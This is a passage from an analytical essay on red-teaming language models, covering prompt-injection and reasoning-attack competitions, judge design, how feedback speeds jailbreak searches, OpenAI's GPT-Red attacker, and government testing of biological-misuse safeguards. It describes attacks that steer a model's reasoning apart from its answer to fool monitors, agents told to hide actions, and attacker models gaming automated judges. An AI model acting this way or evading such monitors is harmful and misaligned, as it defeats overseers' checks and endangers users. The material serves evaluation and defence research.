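These extra criteria lower the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the other criteria in only about 53% of those cases, so its reported success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in 24% of the cases where it carried out the action. If the action alone had counted, Gemini's success rate would have roughly doubled and Opus's would have roughly quadrupled, to about 2%. Gemini's rate would then have been about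 8 times Opus's, rather than 17 times.

Many participants tried to conceal their attacks, but knowing that an attack had to stay hidden evidently didn't make it easy to hide. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies, and found that in about 44% of attempts the participant told the agent to act silently or hide the action. Those attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts and 3.9% for those that dictated the agent's reply. Different people used these strategies on different models, so the figures can't show which one works best.

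*D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter scoring system for a different kind of attack. It is a benchmark of hostile system prompts that make a model reason harmfully while its answer to an ordinary user looks harmless. In one scenario, a history assistant has to nudge users towards conspiracy theories about sensitive events and answer everything else normally. Four models (o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova Premier) score each transcript from 0 to 10 on several criteria, and the lowest score on each criterion counts.

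Taking the lowest of the four judges' scores reduces false successes but misses more real ones. Suppose each judge passes 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, and their errors are independent. Then only 66% of real successes would pass all four judges, compared with 0.01% of failures. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also targets, so they helped judge attacks on themselves. That matters more under this rule than under an average, because a single judge that underrates attacks on itself decides the result. Krishna and colleagues don't report whether either judge did this.

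### The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge

The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, a public competition, gave testers nearly all of this information at once. Gray Swan, which also hosted Dziemian and colleagues' competition, ran it from 10 to 31 May 2025, with a warm-up week followed by two weeks with prizes. Gray Swan (2025) announced that an attack would succeed if the model's reasoning reflected harmful intent, even if its answer looked harmless.

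According to the rules page for Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, participants could read the assistants' system prompts and watch the reasoning traces as the models wrote them. They could also read the judges' criteria and prompts, and they received scores as well as a pass or fail. The rules banned automated tools, so participants wrote every submission by hand.

The challenge covered four kinds of attack:

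- using indirect prompt injection against an agent
- writing a malicious system prompt for an assistant that other people will use
- adding a malicious fragment to a safe system prompt
- cooperating with the model to pass on forbidden information in pieces that filters miss

The scenarios often required the model to misbehave only under certain conditions. In one, a search assistant had to include disguised malware in its summaries, but only for questions in Ukrainian. In another, a medical assistant had to recommend lethal doses of particular drugs while sounding competent. For every kind of attack except the last, Gray Swan wrote test cases in advance, and an attack had to work on all of them.

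Croft reports in *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* that participants made 64,844 submissions against eight models whose names they didn't know, and that 4,389 (6.8%) passed. The models produced 606,345 replies, or about 138 for each successful submission.

Although the pass rate was low, testers with this much access and a reason to persist eventually succeeded at every behaviour against every model. Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Leaderboard* lists, for each model, the first person to do this in each prize week. In the first prize week, someone had done it against Grok 3 Mini on the opening day, and against all eight models by the end of the next day. In the second, it took until 30 May, six days after the start.

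### Steering the reasoning and the answer separately

Croft's main finding is that sufficiently detailed instructions can steer a model's reasoning separately from its answer. A model can reason harmlessly and then give a harmful answer, or plan something harmful and then politely refuse. In one participant's role-play, the model kept noting in its reasoning that it should stop, but continued to answer as a threatening character. Croft concludes that developers can't rely on monitoring only the reasoning or only the answers.

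The finding is believable, but it comes from an interview with Gray Swan's staff, and Croft doesn't say how often it happened or on which models. The word "covert" also overstates what it shows, because participants often wrote the system prompt themselves and told the model what to think. In one D-REX scenario, the instructions had to make the model plan nuclear annihilation in its reasoning whatever the user asked, and it did so while answering a question about breakfast. This shows that the model follows instructions about its reasoning, but not that it has harmful plans of its own. Croft adds that it was still difficult to get models to plan beyond what they wrote in the trace, and that many successful attacks openly described the harmful plan there.

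The finding is a warning to red teamers who rely on traces, because an attacker who can edit the system prompt can also influence the reasoning that a tester or monitor later reads.

The scoring rule also shaped the attacks participants looked for. The judges rewarded harmful plans in a trace even when the answer was harmless, so participants had a reason to produce them. Someone who wants to harm users normally gains nothing from such a plan. One participant, who uses the name Schultzika, told Croft that manipulating only the output was easier than manipulating the reasoning. The challenge is therefore good evidence about how controllable reasoning is, but poor evidence about which attacks a criminal would choose.

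### What the challenge can't show

The 6.8% pass rate can't show how much the extra access helped, because nobody ran the same challenge without it. Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where 12.8% of judged submissions passed, isn't a useful comparison because each attack had to work in only one situation, and the targets and scenarios were different. The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge also generated and judged answers more slowly than earlier events, which Croft says led participants to make fewer, better submissions.

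Schultzika preferred the scenarios with clearer judging thresholds, but one winner's preference doesn't show how many extra successes the thresholds produced. Measuring that would require an experiment that randomly assigns testers to see the criteria or not, using the same targets and judge. The experiment would also have to vary separately whether testers see the goal, the test cases and the scoring rule, since only some of that information is privileged.

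### Where D-REX came from

Krishna and colleagues say D-REX's attacks come from a red-teaming competition that lasted a few weeks, but don't name it. It was almost certainly the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge. All seven of D-REX's target models appear on the challenge's leaderboard, and the eighth model there, Nova Premier, is one of D-REX's judges. Two of the scenarios Croft describes, Dosage Drift and Biased Therapy Summaries, are also among D-REX's seven scenarios, and Croft says Gray Swan was preparing a paper on the benchmark.

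The other candidate is Gray Swan's agent competition of March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). It had 44 scenarios and 22 models. None of the models came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but D-REX includes models from both companies.

D-REX has 8,162 samples, nearly twice the challenge's 4,389 successes, even though it covers only seven of the eight models and only the system-prompt attacks. Krishna and colleagues don't explain the count. One successful submission could have produced several samples, because each had to work on several test cases, or the samples may include failures.

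If D-REX's attacks come from this challenge, the people who wrote them could see reasoning traces, success criteria and scores. D-REX's success rates would then describe attacks by testers with privileged access, even when a developer runs the benchmark on a new model without giving anyone extra access.

### Fitting the attack to the test

The main drawback of disclosing test cases is that testers may write attacks that work only on those cases. Suppose a tester knows that the email assistant's inbox contains a message from a colleague called Priya about a Friday deadline. An attack that names Priya and Friday may pass the test but would fail in another inbox. An attack that makes the assistant hide any message about a deadline is more worrying and harder to write.

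Many of the successful attacks Croft saw relied on specific phrases and topics in the test cases, while others used a general scheme that carried over from one case to the next. Croft reports that the general schemes succeeded more often when an attack had to work on every case, but gives no figures.

It isn't always clear whether an attack is realistic or fitted to the test, because many of the scenarios asked for a trigger. If the goal is to make a medical assistant give dangerous advice about one drug, a real attacker would want an attack that reacts to the drug's name. One that reacts to the exact wording of the judge's test question is fitted to the test, but if both pass, the results alone don't show which is which.

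For the history assistant, D-REX's judges require the harmful content to come from the model, and they deduct points if a tester writes the test cases into the system prompt. This catches answers that testers supplied in advance, but it may miss an attack that uses a few words from the test cases as its trigger.

Requiring an attack to succeed on several cases protects better against luck. If an attack works with probability p on each of n independent cases, it passes all of them with probability p^n. An attack that works 60% of the time passes all five of five cases only 7.8% of the time, while one that works 95% of the time passes all five 77% of the time.

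The rule matters even more when testers can resubmit. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing a single case at least once in ten submissions. If it must pass five independent cases in the same submission, the chance falls to about 0.01%. Lucky successes are common. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

Real test cases are not fully independent. D-REX's scenarios include neutral questions, which should leave the malicious behaviour dormant, and attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. An attack might pass the neutral questions nearly every time and fail the others for a shared reason, so the pass rate could be well above p^n. The rule also doesn't prevent fitting if the tester knows all five cases, because the tester can tailor the attack to each one. Testing for that requires at least one case the tester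 hasn't seen.

### Tailored and pooled attacks

D-REX reports two success rates for each model. One uses only the prompts that testers wrote while attacking that model, and the other uses a random sample of 500 prompts from the whole competition.

| Target | Prompts written against this model | Sample of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 28.22% | 0.20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.24% | 7.83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.45% | 12.05% |
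| Qwen 3 235B | 42.01% | 15.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.29% | 22.20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 41.77% | 37.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.72% | 42.05% |

The gap for Nova Pro shows how well attacks transfer from one model to another. It can't show what knowing the success criteria added, because the testers behind both columns worked in the same competition. Prompts written against other models almost never worked on Nova Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as vulnerable to the general pool of prompts as to those written for it. Practising on the actual target therefore gives an attacker a large advantage against some models but little or none against others.

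Nova Pro's two figures are also hard to reconcile. The standard error on the 28.22% implies that D-REX has about 1,060 prompts written against Nova Pro. A random sample of 500 from the whole pool should include more than 50 of them, and about 15 of those should have worked. Only one of the 500 did. Krishna and colleagues may have excluded the prompts written against each model from that model's sample, which would make the comparison a cleaner test of transfer, but they don't say so.

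### Hiding or disclosing the criteria

Hiding the criteria for success protects the measurement. Krishna and colleagues keep D-REX private, run other developers' models on it themselves and return only summary figures, so that nobody can train a model to pass the specific tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* plans a private leaderboard for similar reasons. These precautions guard against developers fitting models to the tests, but testers who know the criteria could likewise fit their attacks to the judge. The benchmark in *Security Challenges* includes only attacks that passed a second, stricter judge after the competition, which reduces the influence of any quirks in the original judging.

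Hidden criteria also waste testers' time. Suppose the email assistant marks the deadline email as read, then mentions this in its summary. The attack fails under the concealment rule. A tester who doesn't know the rule may rewrite the part of the attack that worked, and the owner then pays for attempts that reveal nothing new about the assistant.

Disclosure also makes it easier for testers to challenge bad rulings, because it is hard to argue that a judge misapplied criteria they haven't seen. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* points participants in the agent competition to a document explaining the judging criteria and offers human review when the automated judges err. The reviewers came from the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, the rules for an event at a hacker conference, let participants appeal if they thought the automated grader was too harsh.

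D-REX's published judge prompt contains a mismatch that a careful reader can catch. The scenario is about conspiracy theories, but under the rubric the judge checks whether the model's reasoning recognises a user's vulnerability to radicalisation. That criterion fits a different D-REX scenario, in which religious extremists run a spiritual guide. A judge that applied the rubric literally could reject a successful attack, and a participant who had seen the rubric would have good grounds to appeal.

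Appeals alone push the success rate up, though, because participants have reason to contest wrong rejections but not to report wrong successes. The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge also allowed staff to review attacks that the automated judges had approved, which can correct wrong successes. Croft doesn't report how many rulings either process changed.

An owner can disclose some parts of the test and withhold others. The goal can be public, because a real attacker would know it. Publishing the scoring rule saves effort and makes appeals fairer, although it can also help testers exploit the judge's errors. The best thing to withhold is at least some of the test cases. Testers can practise on some cases while the owner calculates the final success rate on others. If attacks succeed 40% of the time on the practice cases and 25% on equally difficult hidden ones, the 15-point gap is a rough estimate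 of how much the testers fitted their attacks to the practice cases.

Replacing the test cases regularly has a similar effect. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round of their competition, so an attack fitted to an old scenario is of little use in the next round. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. However, changing the scenarios makes it harder to tell whether a different success rate means that the models improved or that the scenarios became more difficult.

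## What testers gain from feedback on each attempt

With feedback, a tester can improve an attack in steps instead of guessing all of it at once. In theory this can cut the number of attempts by a factor of hundreds, and automated attacks on language models do work better when the attacker can revise after seeing each result. But the main experiments gave attackers several kinds of information together, so they don't show how much the judge's feedback contributed. A drawback of feedback is that testers can learn the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

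### From no feedback to token probabilities

| Feedback | In the email example | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | The tester submits the hostile message and hears nothing | Nothing, so every attempt is a fresh guess |
| Pass or fail | Fail | This version didn't work |
| Score | 4 out of 10 for concealment | Whether a change helped, even if the attack still fails |
| Written explanation | The assistant marked the email as read but mentioned it in the summary | Which part of the attack to change |
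| Token probabilities | The model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to comply | How close a refusal came to being a success |

Token probabilities are feedback from the target model rather than the judge. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a tester's first attack has a one-in-a-million chance of making the model start to comply, and the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A tester who sees only the replies will almost certainly get two refusals and can't tell which attack was better. A tester who also sees the token probabilities can tell that the second was a thousand times more likely to make the model start to comply.

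The order of the table is only approximate. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits. A written explanation can contain far more, but it can also be vague or wrong. Token probabilities are the most detailed feedback but give no reasons, so they suit an automated search better than a person. Kang and colleagues' experiment on diagnosis comes closest to measuring the value of explanations, though the explanation came from the target, not a judge.

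### An attack with ten choices

Suppose an attack on the email assistant consists of ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether the message is long and whether it sounds formal, and only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations works. If the tester learns only whether each attempt passed or failed, each failure rules out one combination, so the tester may need up to 1,024 tries, and about 512 on average.

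Now suppose the judge reports how many of the ten choices are correct. The tester submits any combination, then changes one choice at a time. The score rises by one if the new choice is correct and falls by one if the original was. The tester can therefore find all ten correct choices in eleven queries, one for the starting combination and one for each change. With twenty choices, the tester would need 21 queries instead of up to about a million.

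Real scores are usually noisier than this because language models vary their answers, including those used as judges. If the score for the same attack varies with a standard deviation of two points, a single comparison will favor the worse version more than a third of the time. To get only one choice in 40 wrong, the tester has to submit each version about 31 times and average the scores, which takes 341 queries instead of 11.

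The choices can also depend on each other. For example, a formal tone may help only if the message claims to come from a company. Changing either one alone then lowers the score, so the tester wrongly keeps the original. In the extreme case, the score stays at zero until all ten choices are right, and it gives the tester no more information than a pass or fail would.

### What poorer feedback costs against image classifiers

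The clearest measurements come from older research on image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tried to make a standard classifier give each image a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and varied what the attacker could see.

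| Attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attacker who saw only the top label still succeeded on most images, but needed over 200 times as many queries as the one who saw all the probabilities. The extra queries can make an attack unaffordable. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with only the top label. The label-only result is less certain than the others because it covers 100 images instead of 1,000.

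The attacker with probabilities uses them to work out which way to change the image. It adds small random patterns of noise, checks how each one affects the probability of the wanted label, and moves towards the patterns that raise it. In symbols, the estimated gradient is

g ≈ (1/σn) Σ δ_i F(x + σδ_i),

where x is the image, F is the probability of the wanted label, δ_i is the i-th of n random patterns, and σ sets how strong the noise is.

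Without probabilities, the attacker needs a substitute score. It starts from an image that already has the target label and gradually makes it look like the original. To estimate how stable the label is at each step, it adds random noise many times and counts how often the label stays the same. This count is the score, but each one takes many queries.

A red teamer can compare attacks on a language model by how often they succeed, even if the judge reports only pass or fail. An attack that works in 30 of 50 tries is better than one that works in 10 of 50. This doesn't help with attacks that never work, since 50 failures look the same however close they came. It therefore makes sense to start with a crude attack that works and refine it, for example by making an obviously hostile message gradually less obvious while checking that it still works.

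*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's final decision. Against one classifier, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while a leading attack with full access to the classifier's gradients needed about 16,000 runs of the classifier and as many gradient calculations. However, both attacks produced images about equally close to the originals, so the poorer feedback slowed the attack without making the result much worse.

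Detailed feedback can also mislead a tester about how strong a defence is. Brendel and colleagues discuss defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The method had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, and the images were almost as easy to manipulate as before. A decision-based attack, which uses only the model's final decision, worked about equally well with and without the defence. Brendel and colleagues add that randomness in a model can severely disrupt attacks that rely on scores. A tester who relies on a detailed signal should therefore also try an attack that uses only the final outcome, because a model may look robust when the signal is merely unusable.

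These query counts don't carry over to language models, because an attacker can't adjust words in tiny steps the way they can adjust pixels. Richer feedback probably saves queries with text too, but measuring how many requires experiments on text.

### Graded signals against language models

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, argued that a yes-or-no verdict gives an automated attacker too little guidance, and built an attack around token probabilities. For each harmful request they chose the opening words of a compliant answer, y, and calculated a loss for each attack prompt P:

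L(P) = −log Pr(y | P).

The lower the loss, the more likely the target is to start with those words. In the example of the two refusals, the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9.

In each round, an attacker model writes 16 prompts and the software sorts them by loss. A second model compares the sorted prompts and explains what the better ones have in common. A third model uses that explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. The software keeps the most promising sets of instructions, so it can return to an earlier set if a revision makes the results worse. Fifteen rounds produce 240 prompts per request, and by the researchers' count the search needs another 1,920 calculations of the loss.

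They compared this with two earlier methods, PAIR and TAP-T. In both, a language model also writes the attacks, but it bases them on the target's replies and a yes-or-no verdict. All three methods used the same attacker model on 50 harmful requests.

| Target | PAIR | TAP-T | With token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 22% | 32% | 44% |
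| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The new method beat the better of PAIR and TAP-T by 12 to 30 percentage points on every target model except R2D2, where almost every attack worked. The gain was larger with a weaker attacker model, Vicuna-13B. Against Llama-3-8B, Vicuna succeeded on 64% of requests with the new method, compared with 20% with PAIR and 18% with TAP-T. This suggests that good feedback can partly make up for an attacker's lack of skill.

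The new method also benefited more from extra rounds. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR against Llama-2-7B for 15 rounds instead of its usual three, only 11% of PAIR's successes came after the third round, compared with 37% for their own method. After a few refusals, PAIR tended to drift away from the original request.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a graded signal, because the methods also differ in their instructions and in how they search. In the closest thing to a controlled test, the researchers reran the new method on ten requests where it had succeeded against Llama-3-8B-RR after more than one round, but gave the second model the prompts in the wrong order. The method succeeded on five requests when the order was reversed and on four when it was shuffled.

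The information in the ranking therefore seems to matter a lot, but the test is small and the choice of requests exaggerates the effect. The correct order scores ten out of ten only because the researchers picked ten successes, some of which might have failed on a second run even with the correct order.

The second model in this set-up saw the prompts in order of loss, but not the losses themselves. Sabbaghi and colleagues had tried attaching the losses to the prompts, but this confused the fairly weak models they used. A tester may therefore get much of the benefit of a score just from knowing which of two attempts did better.

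The loss is also only a proxy for success. On Llama-3-8B-RR, it stayed high throughout, yet 44% of the attacks worked, because the model could comply without using the expected opening words or refuse first and then comply. Successful attempts still had lower losses on average than failed ones, which was enough to guide the search.

Most commercial models don't reveal all their token probabilities, but an attacker can partly get around this by practising on open models. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran their search on three open models, then tried every resulting prompt on commercial ones. The prompts succeeded on 56% of requests against OpenAI's o1-preview, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP-T. The rate was 10% to 14% when they used prompts from a single open model and tried only the most promising one for each request. All these targets are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about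 current models.

### GPT-Red and access to the target

The most advanced system with public details is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied group of defender models, some of which were learning at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker gets a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders get one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

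GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It writes the attack to a file and sends it to the defender through a tool. The tool can return the defender's trajectory, the token probabilities and feedback from judge models, though not always all three. GPT-Red then edits the attack and tries again. Only the attack it finally submits counts towards its reward.

Wallace and colleagues tested the value of feedback on each attempt, using an attacker with no special training. The attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer, either in N independent attempts or in N sequential attempts where it could see the earlier results. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

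GPT-5.5 also attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack and did about as well as the human participants had on average. With access, its success rate rose significantly. GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of queries.

These results are good evidence that practising on the target helps, but weaker evidence that feedback does, because the GPT-5.5 comparison also gives one attacker more tries than the other. The comparison of sequential and independent attempts holds the number of tries constant, but an attacker that remembers its earlier attempts can avoid repeating them even without feedback. To separate the effects of memory and feedback, the experiment would need a third attacker that sees its earlier attacks but not their results.

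Wallace and colleagues also don't compare GPT-Red with and without the judge's signals, the token probabilities or the trajectories, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. They therefore don't measure the gain from judge feedback alone. That gain could be small, because an attacker that can read the whole trajectory can often tell without the judge whether the attack worked.

In one example from the appendices, the target holds a secret four-digit PIN. GPT-Red finds it by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and using the target's own answers to work out which group contains the PIN. Halving the possibilities each time takes at most 14 tries, while guessing one PIN at a time can take up to 10,000. This reduces the number of tries in the same way as in the ten-choice example.

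In the other, GPT-Red tries to make a model misclassify a message that names two car brands. It writes a short program that runs five versions of the attack five times each. Four versions work every time and the fifth works once. This turns passes and fails into a score, much as the label-only attack on images did. The score is rough, because an attack that works five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%.

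### Successes with nothing harmful in them

A tester who uses the judge's feedback to improve an attack is searching for whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge mistakes some kinds of failed attempts for successes, the tester can end up exploiting that error instead of finding a weakness in the target.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that many early jailbreak papers claimed success rates near 100% but used judging methods that were much more lenient than human reviewers. A model might stop refusing but give an answer too vague to help anyone. The paper introduced a set of requests for specific harmful information and an automated judge that measures how much useful information an answer contains. This judge's ratings matched human judgements more closely than earlier judges' ratings did.

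Sabbaghi and colleagues' attack shows how a search could produce such empty successes. Its loss rewards prompts that make the model start its answer with words like "Sure", whatever comes next. The researchers therefore used a separate judge that rejects vague answers, and they checked every success by hand.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several automated judges and finds that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. The judge's design matters as well as its underlying language model. StrongREJECT, which checks separately whether the model refused and whether the answer is specific and convincing, did consistently well on both datasets in the comparison.

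GPT-Red's training produced attacks that exploit the automated judge. In one example, the target's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attack is a request for a reply in Chinese. The judge counts Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so it scores an ordinary answer in Chinese as a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attacker models.

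This also affects the defence results. One of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 improved over GPT-5.1 consists of short attacks that exploit ambiguities in the instructions or the grading. A better score on this benchmark could mean that GPT-5.6 interprets ambiguous instructions more sensibly, or that it has learned the grader's quirks.

OpenAI uses programs and language models to filter out attacks that break the rules, and these attacks earn no reward. For prompt injection, the attacker may change only the part of the scenario that a real attacker could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. OpenAI sometimes also requires attacks to have a certain length or format.

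Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate it or otherwise change it superficially, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks of prompt injections highly effective, but they base this on reading examples and report no error rates. The Chinese example would also pass a filter that checks only whether the attack is valid, because the error is in the grading.

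Judge errors matter more as targets become more robust. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also counts 1% of failures as successes. If 8.5% of attempts really succeed, about 10% of the successes it reports are false. If only 0.5% really succeed, about two-thirds are false. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in OpenAI's version of the competition, so even a fairly accurate judge could distort the result. When OpenAI ran the competition's original human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a human reviewer found to be an error.

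### Overfitting through repeated feedback

Giving testers repeated feedback on the same test cases can inflate results even if the judge makes no mistakes. The same problem occurs with holdout sets, the data researchers set aside to check a finished model. A researcher who adjusts the model after each check gradually fits it to the holdout set, which then no longer provides an independent check.

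*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the risk of overfitting to a test by counting the possible feedback. After someone receives k bits of feedback, at most 2^k different histories could have led to their next choice. If a choice made without feedback has probability β of looking much better on the test than it really is, the probability after k bits is at most 2^k × β.

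Suppose β is one in a million. Ten pass-or-fail results have 1,024 possible histories, which raises the limit to about one in a thousand. Ten scores from 0 to 10 have 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible histories, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. The formula gives a worst case, so the tester may not have overfitted, but it shows why detailed feedback is riskier than a simple verdict when the test cases stay the same.

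Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could exploit score feedback in a machine learning competition. Participants predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A cheater submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 labels, the vote would get about 61% right on the leaderboard. It would still get only about 50% right on any other labels, because the answers it combines are random.

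In red teaming, the test cases and the judge take the place of the hidden labels. With enough feedback, a tester could therefore fit an attack even to test cases that the owner keeps secret.

It is hard to say how common this is. Blum and Hardt also analysed 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality competition and found little overfitting. Most participants were presumably trying to build a good model. Red teamers get paid for attacks that pass, and finding loopholes is their job, so the problem could well be worse among them.

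### Separate judges for searching and measuring

The simplest way to reduce false successes is to let testers practise with one judge and calculate the success rate with another that they never see. Suppose 100 attacks pass the first judge, of which 60 are real successes and 40 are false. A second judge that accepts 90% of the real successes and 25% of the false ones would leave 54 real and 10 false, raising the share of accepted attacks that are real from 60% to 84%. The share would rise less if the two judges tended to make the same mistakes.

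The second judge has to stay hidden, because testers who learn its verdicts and can submit again will start to fit their attacks to it too. Kaggle, which hosted the photo competition, similarly bases its final rankings on test data that played no role in the public leaderboard. An owner who combines a hidden judge with new test cases is protected against both kinds of overfitting.

Human review catches mistakes that automated judges share, but it is slow, so owners often review only the attacks that the judge marked as successful. Reviewing a random sample of failures as well would show roughly how many real successes the judge missed.

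An owner can also limit the feedback. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives participants a new score only when they beat their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to a million, the limit on the Ladder's worst-case error goes up by about a quarter, whereas under Kaggle's rules at the time the error could grow about 32-fold. Dwork and colleagues propose a similar rule. If a result on the practice data holds up on the hidden data, the researcher learns only that it does, and otherwise gets a value with random noise added.

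These limits work less well if one person has several accounts or participants share what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many test cases as one.

Limited feedback also makes the search less efficient. In the ten-choice example, a judge that reported only improvements of two points or more would hide the effect of any one change, so the tester could not use the eleven-query shortcut. An owner who mainly wants to find failures should give detailed feedback during the search and keep the strict limits for the final measurement, where a misleading success rate does the most harm.

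## Government testers with combined access at AI companies

Governments that test AI companies' safeguards can get several kinds of privileged access at once. In the fullest published case, the UK AI Security Institute spent May to August 2025 attacking OpenAI's defences against biological misuse and found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed. But the testers were also highly skilled and worked for months, so the case doesn't show how much the access contributed.

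### The safeguards under test

Much of the work concerned ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and works in a user's other applications. When OpenAI released it in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes four layers of defence:

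- The model, which OpenAI trained to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold practical detail on research with both good and bad uses.
- A fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology.
- A safety monitor, itself a reasoning model, that reads the biology conversations and decides whether the user may see each answer.
- Account enforcement, in which software and human reviewers look for dangerous users and ban them.

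OpenAI measured the first three layers separately. On difficult prompts from red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs, the model alone answered safely 87.9% of the time. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. If these rates applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of harmful requests would get through. But attackers look for a method that beats every layer at once, and this estimate doesn't show whether one exists.

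### Five kinds of access

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received five things that ordinary users don't have.

| Access | What a tester can isolate with it |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of unreleased safeguards | Whether a weakness survives from one version to the next |
| Helpful-only models | The monitor's mistakes, because the model no longer refuses first |
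| Internal policy guidance on biological misuse | Dangerous content that the monitor missed, as opposed to content that OpenAI allows |
| The safety monitor's reasoning | Why the monitor flagged or cleared a conversation |
| Selective disabling of mitigations and bans | The effect of a single layer, without a ban ending the test early |

Attacking each layer separately can save testers a lot of work. Suppose one in 20 of a tester's ideas gets past the model's refusals, one in 50 gets past the monitor, and the two outcomes are independent. One idea in 1,000 then gets past both, so a tester using the ordinary product needs about 1,000 tries. A tester who can attack each layer alone needs about 20 tries for the model and 50 for the monitor, or 70 in all. This total is a best case because the two successful ideas may not work together. For example, wording that gets past the monitor might make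 the model refuse.

The monitor's reasoning comes from a different model than the target's reasoning trace. It can show that the monitor misidentified the topic of the conversation, or that it identified the topic correctly but put the answer in a permitted category. An attack on the full product succeeds only if the monitor allows the answer, so its reasoning gives the tester feedback similar to a judge's written explanation after each attempt. OpenAI's list doesn't include the target's reasoning, although OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that METR could read GPT-5's reasoning traces in some assessments.

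### What the institute found

The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration in response to a finding.

By the time OpenAI published the system card in July, the institute had completed four rounds and found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The early rounds used the older o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards, so the seven are the attacks that carried over to the new product. OpenAI doesn't report how many others failed to carry over. It patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing.

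In September, OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the whole project, but it doesn't explain how this count relates to the seven jailbreaks. OpenAI says some reports led it to make engineering changes in the product, others to correct how it enforced its policy, and others to train the classifiers further. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

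Testing the whole product was particularly useful because the institute found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Training a better monitor wouldn't have fixed faults that kept content from reaching it.

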